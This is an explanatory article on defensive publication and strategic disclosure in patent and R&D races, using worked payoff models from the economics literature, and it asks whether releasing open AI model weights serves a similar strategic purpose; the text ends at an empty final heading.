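# Strategic disclosure and defensive publication in R&amp;D races, and whether releasing AI model weights works the same way

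## What is defensive publication, and what are open weights?

A defensive publication is a technical description that a firm makes public so that others cannot patent what it describes. The firm gives up exclusive rights to the idea but keeps the freedom to use it. Economists and lawyers have modelled the practice since about 2000. They treat it as a form of strategic disclosure, which means revealing research results to change what a rival does.

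Some artificial intelligence developers spend heavily to train a model and then publish its weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. This looks similar to defensive publication, but does it serve the same purpose? And does it slow or speed up work on the next frontier model, meaning the next model to rank among the most capable in existence?

### The arithmetic of a research race

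In an R&D race, several firms spend on research towards the same goal, and the first to reach it takes most of the reward. Amgen and Genetics Institute raced to develop erythropoietin, a protein used to treat anaemia. Each company patented its own way of producing it and sued the other. Parchomovsky (2000) recounts in *Publish or Perish* that an appeals court upheld Amgen's patent in 1991 and struck down Genetics Institute's, which in effect gave Amgen the American market.

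Strip such a race down to two firms: a leader, which is closer to the goal, and a laggard, which is further from it. Whoever finishes first gets a prize worth V, and the other gets nothing. Each round of research costs a firm c. If p is a firm's chance of finishing first, and T is the number of rounds it expects to pay for, then

expected payoff = p × V − c × T

A firm carries on while this number is above zero. The number excludes money the firm has already spent, because quitting would not bring it back.

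A disclosure can change the chance of winning, the prize, or the cost and length of the race. The chance of winning changes because rivals read. What a firm reveals in mid-race is usually an intermediate result, a finding that helps further research but isn't yet the prize. Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, uses the term strictly, for output with no value except as a step towards the final innovation. The help that a disclosure gives to a rival's own research is the spillover. Gill scores the quality of each firm's intermediate result between 0 and 1. A follower with score b who reads about a leader's better score a moves up to

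b + s × (a − b)

where s, a number between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the spillover. If the leader stands at 0.8, the follower at 0.4 and s is one half, reading the disclosure lifts the follower to 0.6. Because s stays below 1, reading alone never brings the follower level. A follower whose own result was already the better one gains nothing from the leader's.

### Prior art and the shrinking prize

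In a patent race, the prize changes because of how patent offices judge applications. An examiner compares the claimed invention with the prior art, which is everything publicly known before the application, including journal articles, public demonstrations and doctoral theses available in a library. The invention fails for lack of novelty if a single earlier source discloses every element of it in enough detail for a skilled person to make it work. It fails for obviousness if someone of ordinary skill in the field would have found the step beyond the prior art obvious. When judging obviousness, the examiner may combine several sources if there was some reason to put them together.

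The obviousness test is the one that makes strategic publishing practical, as Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000) explain in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*. A firm that could describe the whole invention would normally just patent it. A firm with only part of the answer can't do that, but it can publish the part it has, and every later applicant must then show a sufficient advance over a larger body of public knowledge. In Parchomovsky's phrase, publication "raises the patentability bar". It raises the bar for everyone, including the firm that published. Publishing also asks less of a firm than patenting does: Parchomovsky notes that a few theoretical results may be enough. (Both articles describe American law as it stood in 2000, when priority went to the first inventor. The United States has since moved to a system based on the date of filing, but the two tests remain.)

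Lichtman and colleagues give a worked example that fits the payoff formula. Each firm must spend another 35 on research to compete for a patent worth 100. The leader has a 60 percent chance of winning the patent and the laggard has a 40 percent chance. When the leader publishes some of its results, the patent's expected value drops to 70 because the publication might defeat part of the claim, and spillover narrows the firms' chances to 55 and 45 percent.

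| Situation | Leader's expected payoff | Laggard's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0.60 × 100 − 35 = 25 | 0.40 × 100 − 35 = 5 |
| Disclosure, both firms stay | 0.55 × 70 − 35 = 3.5 | 0.45 × 70 − 35 = −3.5 |
| Disclosure, laggard quits | 1.00 × 70 − 35 = 35 | 0 |

The laggard now expects to lose money, so it leaves. The leader ends up 10 better off, even though it has damaged its own patent and helped its competitor.

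Lichtman and colleagues chose the numbers to make the point, and the result depends on them. The leader's whole gain comes from the laggard's exit. If the laggard stays, perhaps because its managers misjudge the odds, the leader's payoff falls from 25 to 3.5. Spillover works against the leader throughout. With a prize of 70 and a cost of 35, the laggard breaks even at a 50 percent chance of winning, so a slightly more informative disclosure would have kept it in the race. If the publication had cut the prize only to 90, the laggard's expected payoff would have been 5.5, a little more than before the leader published.

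A higher bar also makes the race longer and more costly, because firms must do more research to clear it. *Defensive Publications in an R&D Race* (Bar, 2006) models a contest with many stages in which publication sets both competitors back, prolongs the race and gives the follower a chance to catch up. Suppose the cost of 35 above represents three and a half rounds at 10 each, and a publication adds one more round while leaving the prize at 100. Each firm's expected cost rises to 45, so the follower gains from the delay only if its chance of winning rises from 40 percent to more than 50 percent.

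### Three reasons to publish

Accounts of the practice often run together three aims: lowering the payoff to a rival's research, deterring the rival's investment, and preventing exclusive control.

Parchomovsky's example of two chip designers shows how publishing can reduce a rival's payoff without deterring any investment. Firm A has a design that is 10 percent faster than the best chip available, which is enough of an advance for a patent. Firm B has one that is 5 percent faster, which is not enough. If B publishes its design, A's is less than 5 percent faster than the best public one, and A can no longer patent it. A can still build and sell the chip, but so can everyone else, which makes the research A has already done worth less.

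Deterrence occurs when a disclosure lowers a rival's expected return enough that the rival quits or spends less. Gill suggests Boeing's early publicity for the aircraft it then called the 7E7 as a possible case. Boeing announced the concept in December 2002. A month later it gave the project a development name, which it said signalled its commitment, and in June 2003 it revealed that most of the primary structure would be made of composite materials. These announcements could have deterred a competitor without affecting anyone's patent, because a competitor that became sure Boeing would finish the aircraft had reason to think less of its own prospects.

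In 1956, IBM settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its patents to anyone who asked, which took away much of the point of owning them. *Defensive Disclosure under Antitrust Enforcement* (Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings, 2012) describes the policy of "freedom of action" that followed, under which IBM would keep investing in research and publish its inventions so that no one else could patent them and block IBM from using them. From 1958 it published them in its own journal, the *IBM Technical Disclosure Bulletin*, which was intended for patent examiners. The *Bulletin* carried 119 inventions in its first year and 4,229 in 1990, its peak. The policy could succeed even if every competitor prospered, because IBM only needed to keep anyone from holding exclusive control over its inventions.

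One publication can serve more than one of these aims, but the aims call for different kinds of publication. Some firms use *Research Disclosure*, a journal that has printed such notices since the early 1960s and sends them to patent offices around the world. *Looking for Innovation Beyond the Patent System* (Ganglmair and Kann, 2025) calls the strategy widely used and reports that firms have been able to publish in the journal anonymously since 1968. An anonymous notice blocks a patent just as well as a signed one. But it is a poor way to deter a rival because, as Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings point out, readers can't easily infer anyone's commitment from it. A firm that wanted to deter rivals would want to sign its notice and include as little useful detail as possible.

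### What a weights file holds, and what it leaves out

A weights file holds the numbers, often billions of them, that a neural network ends up with after training. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) describes how training code, running on specialised chips, processes a large body of data to produce the weights. A separate program, the inference code, then applies the weights to whatever a user types in.

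The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model simply as one whose weights the public can download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers can only send requests and receive answers. Researchers who want to experiment on models need somewhat more than downloadable weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) requires the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units the model reads), a full description of the network's architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input and get the probabilities it calculates.

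Someone who holds all this can run the model without going through the developer. They can train it further on their own data, as a healthcare company might with medical records, and study how it responds in more detail than a chat window allows. The developer can't undo a release later, just as it can't take back a publication. An industry letter on Microsoft's website (2026), written in defence of open weights, concedes that released weights are beyond the original developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

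It isn't always as free, though. A large model needs expensive chips to run, and the licence may restrict who can use it. Nobel and colleagues contrast the licences of DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 3.1. DeepSeek allows commercial use, modification and even training other models on R1's outputs. Meta bars a list of uses and requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Few companies are that large, and those tend to compete with Meta.

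The download usually lacks the means to make another model like it. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the public documents for 41 model releases against 24 criteria on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training. Of the 27 releases they class as open-weight, none gave access to the training code or enough information for an outsider to reproduce the data. For 23 of them, the developer stated how much data it had used, but only five met the standard for explaining how the developer had acquired it. The average was 5.19 criteria out of 24, and the best score was 10. DeepSeek's scores fell over successive releases, from 6 for its first model to 3 for V4-Flash.

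A score of zero means that the documents did not meet the full criterion, though they may still contain useful information. Releases disclosed more about methods than about data or code. All 41 described the stages of training, and 37 stated the training objectives. An open-weight release therefore often comes with an outline of the method but seldom with the data or code. Developers can choose to release more. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of openly developed models, describes a release of weights together with training and evaluation code, using only public datasets. Mistral, a French developer, took the more common approach with its 7B model in 2023. It published the weights but declined to give details of the training data, citing "the highly competitive nature of the field".

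The *IBM Technical Disclosure Bulletin* told readers how to do something but gave them no product, whereas a typical weights release gives them a working product and only part of the explanation of how to make it. Weights may therefore not count as prior art, in which case releasing them would not reduce the prize through patent law.

A free model can also reduce V in the payoff formula for anyone selling a similar one, without involving a patent office. That might discourage a developer from building the next model, or push the developer to build one that the free model can't match. If downloading the free model saves a rival work, the rival's p may rise or its c may fall. Whether releasing weights slows or speeds up the race depends on which of these effects is larger, and for which firms.

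## Why would a firm that is losing a research race publish its results?

Losing a patent race can leave a firm worse off than if nobody had won it. The firm has paid for its research, and the winner's patent may now shut it out of the market the research was meant for. A firm that expects to lose can try harder to overtake the leader. It can also publish what it has so far, hoping to leave the leader with nothing to patent.

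### Spoiling the patent

Economists who modelled patent races before 2000 mostly studied how firms win them. In their models the loser accepted defeat, but Parchomovsky thought a real firm had no reason to do so. It would compare what it expects to gain from continuing with what it expects to gain from quitting and publishing, and choose the better option. For the chip designer with only a 5 percent improvement, continuing means finding a patentable improvement before the rival files, while publishing costs very little.

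A firm may expect to lose a research race because it started late, pays more than its rival to borrow, or has put its best people on something else. If it publishes its results, it can keep using them without a licence and may still patent improvements later. Publishing also denies the rival a patent on research it has paid for.

Parchomovsky illustrates the choice with a dice game. Two drug companies each pay $1 to roll a die that has a 1 on three faces and a 4 on the other three. Each sees the other's result and may then pay $1 for a second roll. The points measure progress beyond the prior art, and a patent requires at least 6, so a firm must roll two 4s to get one. The patent holder earns $20 and the other firm earns nothing. If one firm's publication leaves the other fewer than 6 points ahead of public knowledge, nobody gets a patent, and the firms share the market and earn $8 each.

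Suppose one firm rolls a 1 and its rival rolls a 4. The first firm can now reach 5 at best, so it would quit if it couldn't publish. If it can publish, a second roll is worth the $1 it costs. There is a one in four chance that both firms roll a 4 next, which would leave the rival with 8 points and the first firm with 5. The first firm would then publish its 5 and collect $8 instead of nothing, and a one in four chance of $8 is worth $2.

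| | Without publishing | With publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone gets a patent | 43.75% | 18.75% |
| Chance that a publication blocks a patent | 0 | 25% |
| Average research spending, both firms | $3.00 | $3.50 |
| Expected payoff for each firm | $2.875 | $2.125 |

Research spending goes up, and all of the increase comes from firms that would otherwise have dropped out. Expected payoffs go down, which could deter some firms from entering. Parchomovsky then gives one firm a better die, with a 4 on four of its faces. Once publishing is possible, that firm's expected payoff drops by $1.95, from $6.11 to $4.16, while the weaker firm's rises by only $0.11, from $2.39 to $2.50. Parchomovsky thinks the leader might respond by spending more, to finish before anyone can block the patent by publishing, or by spending less, because the expected return from the patent has fallen. The game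 can't show which, because every roll costs the same.

A lot depends on the $8, which Parchomovsky concedes could be much lower, since publication opens the market to every other firm as well. If the shared market is worth less than $4 to the trailing firm, the second roll no longer pays off. It might pay off in a market with two sellers, but it probably wouldn't with ten.

### What the laggard gives up

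In the dice game, the trailing firm has no chance of a patent by the time it decides whether to roll again. Most laggards still have some chance, and Lichtman and colleagues build their laggard model around that. Two firms pay for a first stage of research, which may fail, and neither knows how the other has done. A firm that fails can publish its incomplete results. Both firms then decide whether to pay for a second stage, where either may still win the patent.

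Let V be the value of the intact patent, and let d be the share of that value that a publication destroys. In return, the laggard can compete in a side market made up of the products that the patent can no longer cover. Call its expected earnings there m. If the rival has failed its first stage too, it will also publish, so the side market opens whatever the laggard does. The laggard's decision therefore matters only if the rival has succeeded. With p as its chance of winning from behind, the laggard does better by publishing if

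m > p × d × V

The right-hand side is what the laggard can expect to lose by damaging a patent that might have become its own. Suppose the patent is worth 100 and publication destroys 30 of that. A laggard with a 10 percent chance of overtaking gains from publishing only if the side market is worth more than 3 to it, and one with a 40 percent chance only if it is worth more than 12. Lichtman and colleagues also assume that the two firms together can't earn more in the side market than the publication destroyed, which caps m at 15 here. A firm with a better than even chance of overtaking, which would hardly count as a laggard, would therefore never publish.

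They doubt that many laggards would accept the trade. Anyone who reads the publication can enter the unprotected side market, so m is probably small. Even a slim chance at the whole patent may be worth more. The strategy suits a firm that has nearly lost the race and has a particular advantage in selling the unpatented product.

### Moving the finish line

In Bar's model, the lagging firm instead publishes to stay in contention. The race has many stages, and its state at any moment is fully described by the number of steps each firm has taken beyond public knowledge. Research raises a firm's own number. Publishing a step that both firms know lowers both numbers, because that step becomes prior art.

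Bar finds that firms publish when they are behind and their rival is close to winning. Firms are more likely to publish if they are more patient or have a higher probability of success.

An example far simpler than Bar's model shows the trade-off. A patent requires three steps beyond public knowledge. The leader has two and the laggard has one. Each round, a fair coin flip determines which firm gains a step, and each active firm pays c.

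If the laggard doesn't publish, it must win the next two tosses, so its chance of winning the race is 1/4. The race lasts one round if the leader wins the first toss and two rounds otherwise, or 1.5 on average. If the laggard publishes its one step, which the leader already knows, the leader needs two more steps instead of one, and the laggard needs three instead of two. The laggard's chance of winning the race rises to 5/16, which is the sum of a 1/8 chance of winning three tosses in a row and a 3/16 chance of winning on the fourth toss after losing one of the first three. The expected length of the race rises to 3.125 rounds.

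expected payoff if silent = V/4 − 1.5c

expected payoff after publishing once = 5V/16 − 3.125c

Publishing adds V/16 to the laggard's expected winnings and 1.625c to its expected costs, so it pays only if the prize, V, exceeds 26c. Racing without publishing is worthwhile once V exceeds 6c, so for any prize between 6c and 26c the laggard should stay in the race and publish nothing. If it publishes every time it is behind one step to two, its chance of winning rises to 3/8 and the race lasts 4.75 rounds on average, but the break-even prize is still 26c.

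Changing the assumptions one at a time moves that figure a good deal:

| Change to the example | Prize above which publishing beats silence |
|---|---|
| None | 26c |
| Half of all rounds produce no progress for anyone | 52c |
| The patent needs four steps, so the leader is two away | 54c |
| The laggard earns c/2 a round from an older patent until the race ends | 13c |
| The leader will publish too whenever it falls behind | 78c |

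The second row fits Bar's result on the probability of success, since the extra distance takes more rounds to cover when steps come slowly. The third row fits the result on timing. Publishing helps the laggard less while the leader is still some way from the patent, and the laggard can wait and publish later. Bar also mentions protecting profits from a previous patent as a motive, and the fourth row shows how strong that motive can be. An incumbent that loses its old income when the race ends has reason to prolong it, even if it never wins. In the last row, the two firms keep setting each other back, and the race averages eight rounds.

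Whether a laggard publishes depends on its patience, because publishing delays the prize. A laggard that wins does so in round two if it stayed silent, and in round three or four if it published. Even if research cost nothing, a laggard would stay silent if it valued a prize one round later at less than about 87 percent of the same prize now.

The coin also has to be reasonably fair for publishing to help. If the leader wins three tosses in four, publishing lowers the laggard's chance of winning from 6.25 percent to about 5.1 percent, because the stronger firm's advantage counts for more in a longer race. The laggard in Lichtman and colleagues' model has little hope of the patent and publishes so that it can still sell something, while the laggard in Bar's model still has a decent chance and publishes to gain time.

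### Publishing in place of research

Bar also finds that publication and investment are substitutes, and the three-step race suggests why. If the laggard has not published, winning the next toss brings it level, with an even chance of the patent, and losing ends the race. The toss therefore makes a difference of 50 percentage points to its chance of the patent. If the laggard has published, the same toss leaves it with a chance of either 1/2 or 1/8, a difference of 37.5 points, so it has less reason to pay extra for a quick result.

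The laggard could also get its 5/16 chance by research alone, if it spent enough extra to raise its chance of winning each toss from 50 to about 56 percent. That race would last about 1.56 rounds on average, so research would be cheaper if the extra spending came to less than about 2c a round.

In Parchomovsky's dice game, by contrast, the option to publish raised research spending, because a firm that rolled a 1 had to pay for another roll before it had anything worth publishing. The laggard in the three-step race already has a publishable step. In both cases, the patented invention tends to arrive later or not at all, although some of the knowledge behind it becomes public sooner.

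### Does a partial result really block a patent?

All of this works only if a partial result can stop a patent. Four months after Parchomovsky's article, the same law review printed Eisenberg's direct response, *The Promise and Perils of Strategic Publication to Create Prior Art* (2000). Lichtman and colleagues refer readers to it on how the prior art rules apply to laggards, and raise several legal doubts of their own.

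Parchomovsky argues that the strategy works because publishing is easy. No examiner checks the publication, and the firm can describe several ways of making the invention at once. Hindsight may also help, because people who know how something turned out tend to think it was predictable. Parchomovsky notes that the federal appeals court for patents invalidated about 30 percent of the patents litigated before it between 1982 and 1994 for obviousness or lack of novelty. That is weak evidence of hindsight bias, since many of those patents may simply have been bad, and nobody had yet tested whether the bias affects obviousness rulings.

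Lichtman and colleagues base their doubts on the American rule of the time, which favoured whoever first had the complete invention in mind. If the leader had already reached that point, it still had a full year to file after the laggard published, so the laggard had nothing to lose by publishing but couldn't do much damage either. If nobody had reached that point, publishing could seriously damage the leader's chance of a patent, but the laggard might still win the patent itself and so had less reason to spoil it.

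Much of this objection no longer applies. For US applications filed since March 16, 2013, examiners look at what was public before the filing date, regardless of which firm had the idea first. Inventors still have a one-year grace period, but it mainly covers their own disclosures. A rival's publication can therefore prevent a leader from getting a patent if the leader has finished inventing but not yet filed. Parchomovsky had predicted that such a change would favour firms that want to publish, and *Strategic Scientific Disclosure* (2024) reports that laggards published more after Congress passed it.

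Another of their objections, which doesn't depend on the filing rule, is that courts judging obviousness also consider whether other firms tried to make the invention and failed. A laggard that publishes incomplete results creates a dated record of such a failure. If it keeps struggling afterwards, the leader has a stronger argument that the invention was hard. If it waits and copies the leader's product, courts may treat the copying as evidence of that difficulty too. Its only safe course is to stop working on the invention, which defeats the purpose of publishing for the kind of laggard Bar describes.

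The chip example also makes obviousness seem easier to measure than it is, and Parchomovsky admits that it is hard to quantify. Examiners don't judge it by the difference between 5 percent and 10 percent. If the faster design uses a different technique, it may still be patentable after the slower one is published. A partial result is most likely to block a patent when both firms are taking much the same technical approach.

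### Does publishing simply help the leader?

That same condition determines how much the leader learns. In the three-step race, the leader already knows the published step, so it learns nothing from it. Suppose instead that the firms have taken different routes and the step is new to the leader. The leader can now use it, and both of its own steps are still beyond public knowledge, so it remains one step from the patent. The laggard has made its only private step public and needs three more. Its chance of winning falls from 1/4 to 1/8, so publishing isn't worthwhile however large the prize.

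When both firms are on the same research path, then, publishing does more to block the leader's patent and teaches the leader less. But the laggard often can't see which path the leader is on. If it guesses wrong, it may give the leader a missing piece of the research and also prompt it to file for a patent sooner.

A laggard can reduce the risk of teaching the leader something if it publishes where the leader is unlikely to look. Lichtman and colleagues cite legal authority suggesting that a foreign-language paper in a single foreign library may count as public. Such a paper could defeat a patent application without informing the leader in the meantime.

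### Paying for silence

If publishing destroys value, the leader may prefer to pay the laggard not to publish. In the three-step race with a prize of 40c, publishing makes the laggard 0.875c better off and the leader 4.125c worse off, so any payment between those amounts would leave both better off than publication would. The payment could be a cheap licence to the eventual patent.

In Parchomovsky's dice game, a patent earns $20, while two firms sharing the market earn $16 between them. The firms therefore gain $4 in total if the laggard agrees not to publish. If they split that gain evenly, the laggard receives $10, which is the $8 it could have had by publishing plus half of the $4. In the version with unequal dice, bargaining raises the weaker firm's expected payoff from $2.50 to $3.17 and the stronger firm's from $4.16 to $4.84. The stronger firm is still worse off than it would be if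 nobody could publish, because it has to pay the weaker firm not to.

Parchomovsky doubts that firms would often make such deals. A leader that pays one laggard may then get demands from several more, and it can't easily tell which of them hold anything damaging. Parchomovsky also cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's point that secret information is hard to sell, because a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay. Lichtman and colleagues answer that this problem mostly doesn't apply here. The laggard was going to publish anyway, so it can show the leader the finished article and lose nothing if the talks fail.

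The leader could pay the laggard not to publish, but such a deal faces several obstacles. The firms may disagree about how much publication would harm the leader, and the leader can stall while it finishes its patent application. The laggard also has to show that it would really publish. With a prize of 20c in the three-step race, publishing would cost the laggard 0.375c, so a leader that knew the figures could refuse to pay, expecting the laggard not to publish. Payments between competitors may also break antitrust law. If a deal does go through, the public loses the early disclosure, and the race probably slows because both firms have much less reason to hurry.

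## Why would a firm that is winning a research race publish its results?

A leader has more to lose from publishing than a laggard does. The patent that publication damages will probably be the leader's own, and the published results help the firms behind it. Publishing can still benefit the leader if it makes a rival quit or spend less. The leader is then less likely to lose and can save money by slowing its research.

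Publishing can discourage a rival by making the prize smaller or the race longer, even if the rival already knew exactly where it stood in the race. It can also reveal something discouraging about the leader's position or plans, which may be enough even if the prize stays the same.

### Cutting the prize

In the worked example from Lichtman and colleagues, publishing cut the value of a patent from 100 to 70, and the laggard quit. This works only within a fairly narrow range, where publishing reduces the patent's value by more than about 22 percent but less than 40 percent. The laggard has a 45 percent chance of winning and a cost of 35, so it quits only if the patent's value drops below about 78. The leader gains from publishing only if the value stays above 60.

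Lichtman and colleagues' general model adds uncertainty about who is ahead. As in their laggard model, neither firm knows whether the other's first stage of research has succeeded. They look for an equilibrium in which every firm that succeeds publishes, and neither firm would want to change its strategy on its own. In this equilibrium, a firm that has failed quits when it sees its rival publish. If both have succeeded, both publish and carry on. If neither publishes, each can conclude that the other has failed too, and the race continues.

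For this to hold, the damaged patent must be worth too little to keep a firm that is behind in the race, but enough to keep a firm that is level. The leader must also prefer publishing to silence. As before, V is the intact patent's value, d the share that publication destroys, and m the publisher's earnings in the side market. Let p be the leader's chance of the patent if it stays silent and the laggard races on, and q its chance if it is alone. The leader publishes if

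m + q × (1 − d) × V > p × V

The leader's decision to publish matters only if its rival has failed. A rival that had succeeded would publish anyway, which would weaken the patent whatever the leader did.

If m is zero and the leader is sure to succeed once alone, the condition simplifies to d < 1 − p. A leader with a 60 percent chance of winning benefits from publishing if doing so loses it less than 40 percent of the patent's value, while one with a 90 percent chance benefits only if it loses less than 10 percent. The strategy therefore suits a leader with a serious competitor, since a firm far ahead gains little from the exit of a rival that would probably have lost.

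The American grace period makes publishing safer for a leader that files within a year, because the publication can count against a rival's application but generally not against the leader's own. The leader might then lose much less of the patent's value than the rival does.

In principle, the leader could pay the laggard to quit the race instead of publishing and narrowing its own patent. Lichtman and colleagues doubt that such a contract would work, because it would have to specify what research the laggard may not do on a technology that nobody has finished inventing. The leader would also have to check that the laggard complied, whereas a publication needs no enforcement.

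### Making the race longer

Lichtman and colleagues treat the cost of the remaining research as fixed. Baker and Mezzetti (2005), in *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race*, instead examine how publishing prolongs the race by raising the standard an invention must meet to be patented. They argue that this gives firms a reason to disclose even in fields where they intend to patent.

*Disclosure And Investment As Strategies In The Patent Race* (Baker, Lichtman and Mezzetti, 2000), an earlier version of the work, explains why a leader might want a longer race. A longer race costs more, which may discourage a firm that was only just willing to compete. The extra time could also help a laggard catch up, as in Bar's model, so the leader is taking a risk.

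IBM may have used disclosure in this way. Gill cites Baker and Mezzetti's calculation that one in six patents issued to IBM from 1996 to 2001 cited earlier notices in IBM's own *Technical Disclosure Bulletin*. IBM was evidently patenting in areas where it also published. That doesn't show that it published to wear out its rivals, because a company with tens of thousands of notices in print would often have to cite itself.

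The laggard's expected payoff in the three-step race shows what the leader has to weigh when deciding whether to publish. A patent requires three steps, of which the leader has completed two and the laggard one. The prize V is 8c, where c is what each firm pays per round. If nobody publishes, the laggard expects a net gain of 0.5c, so it stays in the race.

Now suppose the leader publishes the first step, which both firms already know, so that each firm is one step further from the patent. The laggard would expect to lose 0.625c if it stayed to the end, or 0.25c if it paid for one round and then quit unless it won the toss. It would lose nothing by quitting at once, so it quits.

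The leader is now alone, but it still makes progress in only half of all rounds, so its two remaining steps take four rounds on average.

| | Leader silent, laggard races | Leader publishes, laggard quits |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's chance of the patent | 75% | 100% |
| Average length of the race | 1.5 rounds | 4 rounds |
| Leader's payoff if it pays c a round | 4.5c | 4c |
| Leader's payoff if it pays c/2 a round | 5.25c | 6c |

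If both firms have the same research costs, publishing deters the laggard but leaves the leader worse off. The leader's chance of winning the prize rises by 25 percentage points, which is worth 2c, but the two and a half extra rounds of research cost it 2.5c. If the leader's research costs half as much as the laggard's, it gains from publishing.

When both firms have the same costs, the leader can't gain at any prize V by publishing to make the laggard quit. The laggard quits only if V is below 9c, and the leader gains from its exit only if V is above 10c. At a prize of 8c, the leader gains only if its own research costs less than 0.8c a round. In this race, then, being ahead isn't enough for the strategy to work, because the leader must also be able to do research more cheaply than its rival.

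When a leader publishes to make a laggard drop out, the invention comes later, whether or not the strategy benefits the leader. Lichtman and colleagues make the same point about their own model. The leader's early publication gives the public extra information, and a full patent application usually follows. But if the laggard had stayed in the race, it would have pushed the leader to finish sooner or finished first itself.

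### Publishing a finished invention

In *Defensive publishing by a leading firm*, Johnson (2014) considers a firm that already has a patentable invention and can patent it, keep it secret or publish it. A firm that chooses to publish must care mostly about stopping someone else from getting a patent.

Lichtman and colleagues suggest several reasons such a firm might not seek its own patent. It may doubt that the invention will sell well enough to justify the cost of applying, or expect the patent office to reject the application. It may also want to keep most of the technology as a trade secret and reveal just enough to block other applicants.

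Johnson's data suggest that defensive publishing has become more common, mainly in response to fear of bad patents on software and business methods. Johnson describes these as summary data that fit the theory, so they are weaker evidence than a test of why each firm published.

Plantronics, a California maker of telephone headsets, developed a method for reducing microphone noise but couldn't use it immediately, and posted a description on its website to put the idea on record. *Knowledge Disclosure as Intellectual Property Rights Protection* (Ponce, 2007) gives this example and models how such a disclosure affects a rival still working on a related invention. The disclosure lowers the rival's research costs, which encourages it to do more research, but also makes it less likely to get a patent, which encourages it to do less.

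Ponce concentrates on the case in which the encouragement is stronger, where publishing can still be worthwhile. Suppose the innovator earns 100 if the rival fails, 60 if the rival succeeds without a patent, and 20 if the rival succeeds and patents. Without disclosure, the rival has a 40 percent chance of success and would patent half of its successes, so the innovator's expected earnings are 76. If disclosure raises the rival's chance of success to 45 percent but lets it patent only one success in five, the innovator's expected earnings rise to 78.4.

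Here the leader gains even though disclosure makes its rival's research more productive. The gain is fragile, though, because the leader would have been back at 76 if disclosure had raised the rival's chance of success to 50 percent.

### Showing the laggard how far behind it is

So far, the laggard has known its chances, but research is often secret, and a firm may think it is doing much better than it is. In a second example from Lichtman and colleagues, the laggard has a 20 percent chance of winning a patent worth 100 but believes its chance is 60 percent, so it pays the 35 needed to continue. The leader, with an 80 percent chance, expects a net gain of 45.

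The leader then discloses some of its work. Spillover raises the laggard's true chance of winning to 30 percent, and the patent's value falls to 85, but the laggard now sees its position correctly. It can expect only 25.5 in return for spending 35, so it quits. The leader's expected payoff rises to 50.

In this case, the damage to the patent only hurts the leader. If the laggard had learned only that its chance was 20 percent, it would have quit with the patent still worth 100, and the leader would have expected 65. Lichtman and colleagues suggest that the leader should demonstrate its progress to the rival in private. A public demonstration makes sense mainly if the leader doesn't know who its rivals are. Even a private demonstration carries some legal risk, because it may count as public if the rival refuses to sign a confidentiality agreement.

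Information must become public to reduce the prize or raise the patentability bar, so a private demonstration can only change what the rival believes.

In the three-step race, the leader can gain by revealing its progress. Suppose the prize is 5.5c, the leader has completed two steps and the laggard one, and both firms pay the same cost per round. If the laggard wrongly thinks the leader has also completed only one step, it expects a payoff of 0.25c and stays in the race. If it learns the truth, it expects to lose 0.125c by staying, so it quits. The leader is still one step from the patent, but its expected payoff rises from 2.625c to 3.5c. The invention comes later, because the race takes two rounds on average instead of 1.5, but the delay is much smaller than after a publication that adds steps to the race.

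### Convincing the laggard that the leader will finish

A firm that knows it is behind may still hope the leader will give up. Gill models disclosure as a way to end that hope. Disclosing costs a little (the journal *Research Disclosure* charged $120 a page at the time), so a leader that was about to abandon the project wouldn't bother. A rival that sees a disclosure can therefore conclude that the leader plans to continue.

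Each firm has an intermediate result with a score x between 0 and 1. Developing it costs k and yields a product whose value is equally likely to fall anywhere between x and 1, which makes it worth (1 + x)/2 on average. If both firms develop products, competition leaves each with only a fraction h of its product's value. The laggard should develop its result if

(1 + x)/2 ≥ k, when the leader has quit

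h × (1 + x)/2 ≥ k, when the leader is going on

With k at 0.6 and h at 0.8, the laggard needs a score of at least 0.2 to stay in the race if the leader has quit, and at least 0.5 if it hasn't. A leader that proves it is committed can therefore drive out a laggard with a score between 0.2 and 0.5.

Reading the disclosure also improves the laggard's result. If the spillover strength s is 0.6, the laggard makes up 60 percent of the gap. In Gill's model with these numbers, the leader abandons the project if its score is below about 0.33. Between 0.33 and 0.60, it discloses and continues. Above 0.60, it continues without disclosing.

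The leader hides its best results because the laggard would learn too much from them. If the leader discloses a score of 0.9, a laggard at 0.2 rises to 0.62 and develops a product, though it would otherwise have quit. By contrast, if the leader discloses a score of 0.5, a laggard at 0.4 rises only to 0.46 and quits, though it would otherwise have continued.

In this model, a laggard that hears nothing can't tell whether the leader has given up or has a result too good to disclose. It then needs a score of about 0.35 to continue, which lies between the two thresholds. The leader has less reason to withhold results when spillovers are weaker, and if s is 0.375 or lower, it discloses every result it means to develop.

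The cost of development and the strength of product competition can each remove the leader's reason to disclose. If k is only 0.3 and h is 0.8, every laggard continues whatever the leader does, so disclosure would only help the laggard. If k is 0.3 and competition is so strong that h is 0.4, the leader always continues, and the laggard knows this. A laggard with a score below 0.5 then quits even without disclosure. Gill stresses this result in the version published in 2008, where a leader with low development costs deters the laggard equally well without disclosing.

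High costs, by contrast, can make disclosure safe for the leader. With k at 0.6 and h at 0.55, no laggard could profit from competing with a committed leader, however much it learned from the disclosure, so the leader can disclose whenever it continues. If h is 0.5 or less, there is also an equilibrium in which the leader discloses nothing and the laggard still quits.

The variable h can also represent each firm's chance of winning a patent that both firms have a claim to. A patent office stricter about contested patents would lower h and drive more laggards out of the race. Gill finds that this could sometimes improve welfare, because fewer firms would duplicate each other's work.

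The deterrence depends on the laggard believing the disclosure. Gill assumes the leader can disclose only its true score, in enough detail for the laggard to check it. Product announcements often give less detail. Gill quotes marketing research from 1995 in which competitors complained that Microsoft sometimes announced software it hadn't yet developed. An announcement that reveals almost nothing gives a rival little knowledge it can use, but the rival also has less reason to treat it as a commitment.

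### When a breakthrough is worth revealing

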